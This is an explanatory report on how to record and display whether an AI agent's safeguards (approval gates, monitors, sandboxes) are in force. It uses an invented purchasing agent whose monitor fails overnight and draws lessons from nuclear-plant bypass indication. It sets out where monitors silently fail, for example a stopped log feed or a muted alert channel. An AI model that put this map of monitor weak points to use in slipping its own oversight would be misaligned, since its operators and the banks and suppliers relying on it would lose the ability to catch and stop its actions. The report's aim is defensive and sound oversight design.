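# Recording and showing the oversight status of AI agents

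## What an agent's oversight status is and who depends on it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. It may send emails, move money, edit files or call on other agents. Its operators usually set up safeguards, such as a person who approves certain actions, a program that monitors the rest, and an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from spreading. Safeguards can fail, and operators can also switch them off or never install them. An agent's oversight status is the safeguards that apply to it at a given time, the actions they cover, and their condition. Customers, suppliers, banks and auditors often have to assume that status because they cannot check it.

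In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent works around the clock at 40 actions an hour, comparing prices, writing to suppliers and paying invoices. A second program, the monitor, reviews each action and alerts a manager if one looks wrong. One night the monitor fails at 02:00. Nobody detects the failure until 02:30, and the monitor is not back until 05:00. The agent keeps working and takes 120 unreviewed actions in those three hours: 6 payments, 30 emails to suppliers and 84 internal steps. The first 20 (1 payment, 5 emails and 14 internal steps) happen before anyone detects the failure and are marked "monitored".

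Suppose that by 02:10, six or seven actions into the gap, the agent has made the half hour's only payment. The manager is asleep, and her dashboard shows a green light and no alerts. A supplier's sales agent has just received an order by email, marked as monitored like every order before it. The bank has received a payment instruction with valid credentials, an ordinary amount and the same mark. An auditor who reads the log months later will find orderly entries for that night, in the same form as those from the night before.

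All four would have acted differently had they known. The manager would have paused the agent, or let it keep comparing prices but held its payments until morning. The supplier could have had its sales agent wait for a person's confirmation before shipping. The bank might have delayed the transfer. The auditor, who cannot read a whole year of entries, would have reviewed those 120 actions first. Even if all 120 were sound, the supplier and the bank acted on a false premise, and such decisions are hard to reverse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that once an action commits two organizations, the one that started it cannot reverse it alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which run at human speed.

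### The basic terms

Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world toward long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, a test that is easier to apply to data. Reid and colleagues require a loop in which the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They also separate the model, which plans, from the harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions. The harness is a natural place for approval steps and other safeguards.

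A safeguard is any gate, monitor or sandbox that limits or watches what an agent does. A gate holds an action until a person or rule approves it. A monitor is a person or program that reviews actions during or after the run and can raise an alarm. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. Policy documents have other names for gates and monitors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "in-the-loop" approval checkpoints and "on-the-loop" monitoring, along with batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

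The common phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. For example, a manager who approves "restock printer paper" has not checked the account number on the invoice.

A safeguard can exist without working. According to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), many systems show the user that an agent runs in a sandbox, but not the sandbox's health, such as its age or any evidence of leakage. A status record therefore lists each safeguard as in force, degraded, off or unknown, and "unknown" never counts as "in force".

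An agent is in an unsafe operating state when a safeguard that others rely on is degraded or off, or its status is unknown, whether or not the agent has done harm. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it allows that experienced users may simply take on harder work. A user who knowingly replaces an approval step with close attention has misled nobody. But if a supplier still relies on an approval step that the operator turned off last week, the agent is in an unsafe operating state.

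A downstream party is anyone who receives an agent's requests or outputs or is accountable for them, such as the supplier. A downstream party that bases a decision on a stated status is a relying party. The bank becomes a relying party at 02:10 if it releases the payment because of the mark.

### Capability, good behavior and disclosure

An agent's oversight status is distinct from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background without supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with one scale for what an agent can inherently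 do and another for the autonomy its organization allows it. An agent's position on the capability scale informs how much autonomy it is allowed but does not determine it.

Both of these ratings describe what somebody designed or permitted, and oversight status is further from capability than either. The purchasing agent's design and permissions are the same at 02:10 as they were at 01:50, but its oversight status has changed. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue autonomy certificates, so that other developers and other agents can learn how an agent behaves. Such a certificate would have helped the supplier decide whether to deal with the company at all, but it would not have helped with the order that arrived that night.

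An agent's oversight status matters even when the model behaves well. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, its principal realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. This could happen with a well-behaved model because the fault lies in how the company set up its access system. A confirmation step before the final commitment would have caught the problem. An agent may also behave badly while every safeguard around it is in force.

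An agent's oversight status is also different from the fact that it is an AI. Payment networks have begun to disclose that fact. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognize that an agent made a purchase rather than the cardholder. With such a signal, the invented company's bank would know that software had sent the payment, but not that nothing was monitoring the software.

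### Why the status is hard to see from outside

An agent's oversight status can change in the middle of a run, and failure is only one cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers use performance data to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed, so a well-managed agent should have fewer of them over time. Cost is another reason to reduce oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight is expensive and can undermine the main reason for having an agent, its ability to work on its own. What an outsider learned about the safeguards last month may therefore no longer be true.

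Two deployments of one model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic describes autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system" but a result of the model, the user's habits and the product's design together. If two companies license the same purchasing agent and only one requires approval for large payments, the emails a supplier gets from each may still look identical. Human involvement varies with the task too. In Anthropic's data, some form of it appeared in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones.

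Knowledge of the safeguards is also split among companies. A model developer trains the model. A platform builds it into an agent product, often with its own gates and logs. An operator, here the purchasing company, sets the limits and runs the agent from day to day. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the platform a "deployer" and the operator a "user", and concludes that no single actor in this chain has a complete picture. Developers understand their model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while operators understand their own use but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. The recipients, here the supplier and the bank, are at the end of the chain and experience the AI's action without having had any part in producing it.

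Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may not learn of a risk: companies keep it confidential, companies don't know they have created it, or it arises only when the companies' technologies interact. These reasons are about risk in general, but they seem to apply to safeguards too. For example, when a platform changes the format of its log, another company's monitor that reads the log can stop working, though neither company has done anything it would think to report.

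Even a model's developer can see little of how agents that use the model are overseen. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Anthropic had its model Claude infer the safeguards from the context of each call, and the company cannot reliably link separate requests into one agent's session. Claude often overestimated human involvement, so Anthropic treats the 80% as an upper bound on direct human oversight, but customers may also have human reviewers downstream whom Anthropic cannot observe. A supplier dealing with another company's agent by email has much less information. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity": outsiders cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another organization's agent, and each organization's logs and monitoring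 stay in-house.

Published documents often omit important details about how agents are overseen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines what a reader could reconstruct from 63 public sources on agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Tool access was clearly visible in 40 sources and monitoring traces in 37. Only 6 clearly showed the placement of checkpoints, the points at which someone can still stop an action, and only 4 clearly showed how independent the checks on the agent's work were. The systems may well have controls that the sources do not disclose. However, Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, so ordinary product documentation may well reveal less. Even a complete document would describe how oversight is meant to work, not its condition at a given time.

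Downstream parties also need different information from a status. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that operators need current risk signals, while auditors need permissions, policy versions and retained decisions. Users need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change. An affected third party may need to know only which action involved it, under what authority that action was taken, which organization is responsible and how to seek a correction.

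### Three measures for making agents visible

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they examine three measures for increasing it. Later writers on agent governance often draw on their work. For example, Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability. He starts from the old problem that someone who delegates a task knows less than the party that carries it out.

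An agent identifier is attached to an agent's output and shows that an AI agent was involved, and possibly which one. It can be a watermark in an image or a short header on a request to a web service. Designers have to choose which outputs carry it, who can see it (for a payment, perhaps the bank, the other party or both) and whether it identifies a particular agent. They can also attach an "agent card" that lists test results for the underlying system, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the companies and people behind the agent. A service provider could refuse requests that lack certain guarantees.

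With real-time monitoring, the company that serves the agent, or the provider of a tool it uses, analyzes the agent's activity as it happens and can flag a problem, block an action or pause the agent until the user confirms. Chan and colleagues expect this work to be largely automated because of the speed and volume of the activity. They think it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as spending caps or bans on leaking sensitive data. Real-time monitoring does not require anyone to store what the agent did, which matters to customers who want their data kept private.

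Activity logs store an agent's oversight status. They record selected inputs and outputs, in more or less detail depending on the risk, so that investigators can later trace a harm to its source. Some logs may have to be kept after the agent is gone, because harm can surface late.

If the invented company had adopted all three measures, the bank would have known at 02:10 which company's agent sent the payment, and the log would have held every action since the failure. But real-time monitoring had failed, and the other two measures would not necessarily reveal this. Chan and colleagues list "the degree and ease of human oversight" among the possible entries on an agent card, but they give no format for it and no way to check it or keep it up to date. They also allow logs to record changes in the agent's state, such as an update to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). However,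 a monitor is usually a separate program, and its failure does not change the agent. An absence of alarms does not help, because the list of alarms is empty both when there is nothing to report and when the monitor has failed.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter test for compliance documents, which should be faithful, current and actionable enough for someone to decide whether to permit, halt or reverse an agent's action. An oversight entry that was faithful to the design when written in spring may fail this test by autumn because it is out of date. Chan and colleagues offered their measures as options for further study, and they state that visibility alone is not sufficient. Their idea that service providers could make access conditional would suit oversight status well. For example, the bank could hold payments from any agent whose monitor is off, provided that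 it had status information it could trust.

Giving the bank such a status takes several kinds of work. The company has to describe its safeguards in terms that a supplier and a bank will read the same way, and detect a failed monitor, preferably within half an hour. It has to record the gap in monitoring in a form that an auditor can check, and prove the status to people who do not trust its word. It has to send the status with each order and payment, and when 20 actions have already gone out with a false status, it has to correct what the recipients believe. It also has to display the status so that the manager notices a change, and report serious gaps to regulators and the public. Finally, it has to restrict who sees this information, because a thief could also use the news that a purchasing agent is unmonitored.

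## Deciding what the status record must say

Companies often describe an agent's oversight in a single word, such as "supervised", "sandboxed" or "gated". "Gated" can apply even when nobody reviewed the order, but a supplier who reads the word on an order will probably assume that a person reviewed and approved it.

### What "gated" can mean

In the strictest arrangement, the agent waits for a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a Manual mode that comes close to this, asking the user before most file edits, system commands and network requests. Another mode lets the agent edit and delete files in its working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default when people start Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

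Many products ask for approval of risky actions only, and they draw the line in different places. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information. Some command-line agents ask for confirmation of file edits and commands, while some browser agents ask only at steps such as logging in or paying. Whether an action counts as risky can also depend on how a tool's maker labels the tool. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex, the company's coding agent, requires approval for destructive calls to outside tools when the tool is labeled as destructive. If the maker left out that label, this rule would not apply, though another rule might still stop the call.

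A person can also approve a whole batch of actions at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent writes a plan and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. Accepting can also reduce the approvals required afterward, because one option is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode. Some requests to run a single command include a similar option. If the user chooses one of these options, an auditor would find a human approval in the log, followed by a long run of actions that no human approved.

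Finally, an automatic rule can give the approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a gate that scans the code an agent has written and pauses the agent if it finds a sensitive tool. The agent resumes after explicit approval "or automatic approval, if configured". For example, a company might let a rule release any payment under $5,000 to a known supplier. Such a rule does limit the agent, but a bank should not mistake it for a person's judgment.

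The timing of oversight matters too. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common patterns: approval before an action, review after it, and a halt only when a risk signal appears. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts an agent's request made after an irreversible action as notification, not control. Even prior approval may have no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action, and its author reports that a personal approval queue failed an audit of whether it gave effective control.

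"Sandboxed" is just as vague. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes for Codex: the agent can only read files, can also write within its workspace, or has no sandbox restrictions at all. A separate setting, with three common values, determines when the agent must ask for approval, so there are nine combinations. An agent can have a tight sandbox and never ask for approval, or ask often while having no sandbox.

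### The fields of the record

The record needs at least eight fields for each safeguard: the agent and its version, the safeguard and its version, the actions it covers, its condition, who operates it, when someone last checked it, how they checked it, and when the entry expires. Gates, monitors and sandboxes each need an entry even if the operator never installed one. Otherwise a reader cannot tell a missing safeguard from one the operator forgot to list.

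The agent's name alone is not enough to identify it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running instance, and the authority that a person or organization has delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of instances at once, and a monitor may watch only some of them. Many companies would struggle to fill in the identity field. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

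The record needs to include the safeguard's version number because an update can change what the safeguard does while its settings stay the same. Before version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, some automated runs with no mode set could start in auto mode. They now start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged a way to approve it. If the monitor is an AI model, the version should identify that model. Anthropic lets users of auto mode choose the reviewing model, and two models may well disagree about the same action.

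The status record should list the covered actions by type, because a percentage alone can mislead. Only 6 of the invented purchasing agent's 120 actions that night were payments, so a monitor that covered 95% of its actions could have missed every payment.

The condition field has four possible values:

- In force: the safeguard works as described on all the actions it is meant to cover.
- Degraded: it works on only some of them, or works late or less reliably. A monitor that keeps up with payments but is an hour behind on emails is degraded.
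- Off: the agent's actions go ahead without it, whether it failed, somebody switched it off or nobody ever installed it.
- Unknown: no current check supports any of the other three values.

Nuclear plants make a similar distinction between degraded and inoperable equipment. The recorded status must describe the running safeguard, not its settings. *NovaFabric* (2026) documents a tool that records agents' runs and can enforce policies through gates, which depend on a separate program. If that program is missing, the tool issues a warning and allows every request except one kind of release into production. An operator who copied the status from the list of configured policies would write "in force" when the gates were off. Claude Code's auto mode handles one such failure the opposite way. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions and returns no verdict on one, Claude Code denies that action.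 A gate that fails this way may stop useful work, but it does not let unreviewed actions through, so the record should not call it "off".

The field for who operates the safeguard should name an organization and state whether the reviewer is a person or a program. OpenAI lets Codex users send approval requests either to themselves or to a reviewer agent. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as "human or AI", so "approved by the user" may not mean that a person approved anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends also distinguishing mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, such as a verified signature, from attentional gates, which depend on someone's attention. The author's configuration lists seven classes of action, with the type of gate and a named owner for each. A mechanical gate could still have held a payment at 02:10, while the manager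 was asleep.

Some tools already show when an agent last reported. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system in which the program that runs an agent sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to a central service. Operators can check when the service last received a signal from each program and how fresh that information is. A safeguard's record needs the same kind of timestamp, but a heartbeat from the program that runs the agent proves little about the agent's monitor.

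The record must therefore include how someone checked the safeguard. The operator may have tested it, received its heartbeat, read its settings, or simply declared that it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a demanding test for gates, in which the tester follows a proposed action all the way to its lasting effect and injects the failures that the gate is supposed to handle. Recording the method of checking lets a reader distinguish declared status from verified status, and weak checks from strong ones.

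The last field, expiry, needs more than a time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, requires two things of any piece of evidence. In slightly simplified notation, evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the state of the system and its surroundings at that time. Suppose the company tests its monitor at nine in the morning and gives the agent a new payment tool at noon. The test is still recent and genuine, but it may not apply to payments made with the new tool. The expiry field should therefore give a time and also the changes that end the entry early, such as a new model, tool or safeguard version. Once an entry has expired, its condition becomes "unknown".

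### A level, a list or a certificate

Eight fields for every safeguard are a lot to read, so operators may prefer a summary. The shortest summary is a single level. Feng and colleagues define five levels, each named after the role the agent's user plays.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Planning stays with the user; the agent acts only when invoked or approved |
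| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Control can pass either way; both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs approval for a consequential action | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

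Levels are easy to understand and compare, and other researchers have adopted this scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to rate the risk of agents that companies build themselves, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry can build on. Staufer and colleagues, whose team includes Feng, apply the levels to the agents in their index.

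A single level can also leave out a lot. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on what the user asks for. They place HubSpot's Breeze agents at levels 1 to 3 while a business designs them, but at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers. Level names can mislead readers about who is advising whom, because scales differ in whether they name the AI's role or the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several rival scales, including one in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". In Feng and colleagues' scale, level 2 is the user as a collaborator and level 3 is the user as a consultant.

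The main problem with using a level to record oversight status is that it describes the agent's design, which does not change when a safeguard fails. The purchasing agent was at level 5 all night because the manager gave no approvals and could only watch and stop it. If the company had required her approval for large payments, the agent would have been at level 4, but the role name "approver" would not have shown whether a monitor was running for smaller payments or whether she read what she approved. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level.

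A list of separate facts avoids these problems. Shajari describes what an agent may do along several dimensions, including permissions, limits, autonomy, approvals and environment. One arrangement ranks below another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension. Suppose a company doubles its agent's spending limit and starts requiring approval for every payment. The new arrangement is looser in one respect and tighter in another, so neither ranks below the other, and a single number could not show both changes. With a list, the bank can look at the entries about payments and ignore the rest.

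Two companies may read the list differently. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for cases where organizations use the same field names or status flags but mean different things by them. A shared format does not prevent this, because companies can still disagree about what an entry in a field means. One company might write "in force" for a monitor that reviews every payment within a second, while another might write it for a monitor that reviews a sample the next morning. The companies therefore have to agree on definitions of the four conditions as well as on the fields.

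It is better to keep the list of safeguards and their conditions as the record, and to derive any one-word status from it by a published rule. A company can always compute a summary from the list, such as the worst condition of any safeguard that covers payments, but nobody can recover the facts from the summary alone.

Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate is a third kind of summary, which sets the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer gives an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body runs its own tests before it issues the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level by how much user involvement it needs to reach a chosen success rate on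 a set of tasks, starting with no help and adding more involvement in each round.

A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. That suits facts that change slowly. But the failure of a separate monitor doesn't change the agent's model, prompts or tools, or the software it works in, so the purchasing agent's certificate would probably have stayed valid all night. A maximum also doesn't show how much oversight the agent is getting now.

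Shajari's system sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority and a current limit beneath it. The limit drops when a control fails or evidence stops applying, for example from trading freely to only making recommendations, and can rise again once new evidence supports it. Shajari tested this only in scenarios for a trading agent with a simulated broker, so how well it would work elsewhere is unknown. The same division still makes sense for oversight status, with a certificate setting the ceiling and the status record showing the current limit.

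### Testing the fields against a definition of attestation

Reid and colleagues' framework for agents that deal with other organizations can be used to check the eight fields for gaps. They define an attestation as a verifiable claim that another party can use without trusting the issuer. Their examples for an agent are its model version, capability bounds, permission set and guardrail set. Proving such claims is a separate problem, but the examples show what an outside party might want to know.

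The record covers two of the four. The model version fits in the first field if the operator names both the model and the agent built on it, and the guardrail set corresponds to the list of safeguards. Capability bounds and permissions have no field, because "actions covered" describes what a safeguard applies to, not what the agent is able or allowed to do. This gap matters because the eight fields alone might not distinguish an unmonitored agent that can only compare prices from one that can pay invoices, though the second is a much greater concern.

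The record should therefore include a ninth item, a link to the agent's current permissions and limits. This link needs a version and an expiry too. The procurement agent in Reid and colleagues' example overspent because it relied on a limit that its company had since lowered.

None of the four examples covers whether a guardrail is working, when anyone last checked it, or how long the result of that check stays valid. Reid and colleagues offer them as examples, not a complete list, so the omission is not a fault in their definition. But a company that attested to only those four items could have sent the bank an accurate statement at 02:10, and the bank would still not have known that the monitor was off.

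### The purchasing agent's record at three times

Suppose the invented company tests its monitor at half past every hour. The test sends the monitor a fake payment to an unknown account and checks that an alarm follows. Here is the monitor's entry at three times that night, alongside the monitor's true condition.

| Field | 01:59 | 02:10 | 02:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent 3.2, instance 1 | Purchasing agent 3.2, instance 1 | Purchasing agent 3.2, instance 1 |
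| Safeguard and version | Action monitor 1.8 | Action monitor 1.8 | Action monitor 1.8 |
| Actions covered | All | All | None (normally all) |
| Condition | In force | In force | Off |
| Operated by | The company; a program reviews | The company; a program reviews | The company; a program reviews |
| Last checked | 01:30 | 01:30 | 02:30 |
| How checked | Fake payment; alarm followed | Fake payment; alarm followed | Fake payment; no alarm |
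| Expires | 02:30, or on any version change | 02:30, or on any version change | 03:30, or on any version change |
| *True condition (not in the record)* | *In force* | *Off* | *Off* |

The 02:10 entry is false, even though the company filled it in correctly. The test at 01:30 took place and the monitor passed it. No version has changed, and the entry does not expire for another 20 minutes. Every field matches the 01:59 entry, so even a careful reader could not detect the failure from the 02:10 entry. That entry supports only the claim that the monitor worked at 01:30. A bank needs the whole entry, not just the word "monitored", to see that this evidence is 40 minutes old and decide whether that is recent enough for a payment.

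If each entry lasts until the next test, the number of actions an agent can take while its recorded status is false is at most its hourly rate multiplied by the hours between tests. For the purchasing agent, that is 40 × 1, or 40 actions. The monitor failed halfway between two tests, so the actual number was 20. Testing every five minutes would lower the maximum to about 3. Shortening the expiry without testing more often would also reduce false entries, but with a ten-minute expiry and hourly tests, the record would read "unknown" for 50 minutes of every hour.

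Version numbers on the status would let the company stop any queued order or payment that carried the old status, but only from 02:31. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that an agent queues under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the version becomes 42, so the system rejects the order and requires a new authorization. This check needs a newer version to compare against, and at 02:10 the company had none because nobody knew that anything had changed.

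The 02:31 entry gives the current status accurately but doesn't show when the failure began. The monitor passed its 01:30 check and failed its 02:30 check, so it could have stopped working at any point in between. From these entries alone, an auditor would have to treat all 40 actions in that hour as possibly unmonitored, although the monitor reviewed the first 20. To tell which actions were reviewed, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the time of the monitor's last completed review.

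## Detecting that a safeguard is off

The invented company's record was false for half an hour because nobody knew that the monitor had failed. Nuclear power plants have long had a similar problem. Their backup pumps and generators may sit idle for months, and technicians regularly take one out of service to test or repair it. Operators who do not know that it is out of service may count on equipment that will not start. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a rule that calls for plants to indicate automatically whether their safety systems are bypassed.

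The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 explains how to provide this. According to the NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), the guide describes one acceptable method, so plants may use others. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* records that staff reviewed the guide in November 2015 and found nothing that needed changing. The staff had explained their reasoning more fully in 1984, when they objected to the design of River Bend, a plant in Louisiana. Schwencer (1984) sent the objections to the plant's owner in a letter titled *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*. Four rules for agents follow from that letter, and a fifth comes from a later NRC review plan.

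### Five rules from nuclear plants

A display should show automatically that a safeguard is off, because people make mistakes when they update a status by hand. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged manual status boards to be very prone to error. Workers had been taking the wrong systems out of service or returning nonworking systems to service, even though plants already had to verify such changes independently. The owner of the River Bend nuclear plant proposed that operators switch on a "degraded" light by hand after another alarm prompted them. The NRC staff wanted the light to come on automatically, which would also give operators one less procedure to follow.

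The switch that stops an agent's monitor should also change the status record, because an engineer who stops the monitor to update it is probably not thinking about the record. Regulatory Guide 1.47 makes an exception for conditions expected at a plant no more than once a year, but few agent safeguards would qualify, since companies update software much more often than that. Schwencer concedes that automatic indication of every condition is impractical, and accepts manual indication in some cases if a test shows that the system works before it returns to service. At 05:00, the invented company should likewise keep the status at "off" until the monitor passes a test.

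A system's status should also change when anything it depends on is out of service. At River Bend, operators could bypass part of the backup cooling-water system without changing the status of the emergency diesel generator that needed the water. The cooling system had its own indicator, but the operators would have had to work out what else was no longer reliable. Under the NRC's standard definition, a system is operable only if the power, cooling, controls and other support it needs can also do their jobs. By that definition, an agent's monitor is not in force if the log it reads has stopped, even if the monitor's program is still running.

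Operators also need to tell a degraded system from an inoperable one. River Bend's owner pointed out that the generator could still run on the plant's ordinary cooling water. The staff agreed that this was worth showing but would not call the generator operable, because the plant's accident analyses assume that ordinary cooling water is unavailable. They treated a system as degraded if it could work only with such support, and as inoperable if it could not do its job at all. An agent's monitor would be degraded in this sense if its usual reviewing model was down and it was relying on a weaker backup.

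The indicator should also show the effect on the safety function. According to the criteria attached to Schwencer's letter, a display should emphasize how a bypassed component affects the safety systems, and working out a system's status from the status of its parts is especially prone to error. River Bend had one alarm window for each safety system, with a grid of small lights beneath it for the components, so operators could see the consequence first and then look for the cause. On the purchasing agent's indicator, "no one is reviewing payments" is more useful than "queue worker 3 is unhealthy", though an engineer will need both.

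Finally, a fault in the indicator should not disable the safeguard. The NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016) tells reviewers to check this. People can also disable a safeguard while dealing with its warning lights. The NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) describes a case at the Maine Yankee plant, where trouble indications began flashing on a digital control system in March 1993 and a technician rebooted a processor to clear them. The next day an engineer determined that a backup system for shutting down the reactor had been out of action since the reboot.

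An agent's status page should be able to read from the monitor but not restart or reconfigure it. If the page crashes, the monitor should keep reviewing. The monitor's status becomes "unknown" until the page is back, and the company may decide to hold payments until then.

Refineries and chemical plants follow similar practices for trips, the automatic devices that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. When technicians bypass a trip to test its sensor, the control system usually shows the bypass on the operator's screen. Many sites also set a time limit, after which someone has to restore the trip or renew permission for the bypass. Such a limit would suit agents, because an engineer who turns off an approval gate for a two-hour job can easily forget to turn it back on.

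### Indicators that misled operators

Most of these rules concern safeguards that someone bypassed on purpose, so the system can at least detect that someone operated a switch. An unplanned failure is harder to detect, and an indicator can make the problem worse.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 opened to release pressure and then stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut another valve in the same line, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC now lists direct indication of relief-valve position among the requirements that came out of the accident.

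Like the valve's indicator light, a settings page that reads "monitor: on" shows what someone asked for. Evidence of the monitor's work, such as the number of actions it has reviewed in the past ten minutes, is the equivalent of the valve's position. Similarly, after the manager presses "pause", her screen should confirm that the agent's actions have stopped, not just that the system sent the command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends a similar check for an agent's tasks, which is to compare the observed state of the world with the goal and not just ask the model whether it believes it succeeded.

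On December 13, 1992, the overhead alarm panels at Salem Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, stopped updating while the reactor was at full power. The NRC's inspection report (1993) concludes that someone on the shift had most likely mistyped a command at a computer workstation while a switch was in the wrong position. The alarm computer accepted the keystrokes as a valid command and sent nothing to the panels while it waited for more input, which never came.

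The operators took 90 minutes to notice that the panels had stopped updating. A panel that has stopped updating can look just like one in a plant where nothing is changing. They found out only because a separate printer recorded a change in an alarm and the matching panel did not respond. The inspectors found no safety consequences, but they found that the system did not indicate its own failure and that nobody had trained the operators to check it routinely.

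*Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events* (Ibarra, 1993) describes a similar failure at the Callaway plant in Missouri two months earlier. All the main alarm panels failed at one in the morning, but engineers discovered this only two days later, while reviewing operating data. The operators knew the alarm system had a problem but thought it was still partly working, so a status record based on their understanding would have listed it as "degraded" instead of "off".

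These failures turned out to matter less than the NRC first feared. Ibarra counted 110 substantial losses of alarm panels or plant computers between January 1985 and March 1993, about 0.14 per reactor per year. Where he had data, alarm panel losses lasted about two hours on average. He estimated that they added little risk of core damage during normal operation, partly because many important safety functions work automatically, without an operator having to notice anything. His estimate leaves out shutdown, when people have to do more by hand. More than half of the alarm losses happened at shutdown or low power.

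The comparison with agents depends on which other safeguards are in place. In the invented example, only the monitor can stop a bad payment from reaching the supplier's account. If the purchasing agent's bank also enforced a strict spending cap, losing the monitor would be more like losing an alarm panel, because an automatic protection would remain.

### What a monitor depends on

The purchasing agent's monitor is a chain with four links:

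log feed → reviewing model → alert channel → person on duty

The log feed sends a copy of each action to the reviewing model, which flags any that look wrong. The alert channel sends the warning to the manager's phone, which has to wake her at night. A failure at any step affects the monitor's status, but not always in the same way.

| What breaks | What happens | Monitor's status |
|---|---|---|
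| The log feed stops | The model runs normally but receives nothing | Off |
| The log feed drops emails only | The model still reviews payments and internal steps | Degraded |
| The reviewing model stops | Actions pile up unread | Off |
| A weaker backup model takes over | It reviews every action but may miss more | Degraded |
| The alert channel fails | Warnings sit in a file until morning | Off for stopping a payment, degraded for finding one later |
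| The manager's phone is on silent | She sees the warning when she wakes up | Off for stopping a payment, degraded for finding one later |
| Nobody has checked a link recently | The chain may or may not be working | Unknown |

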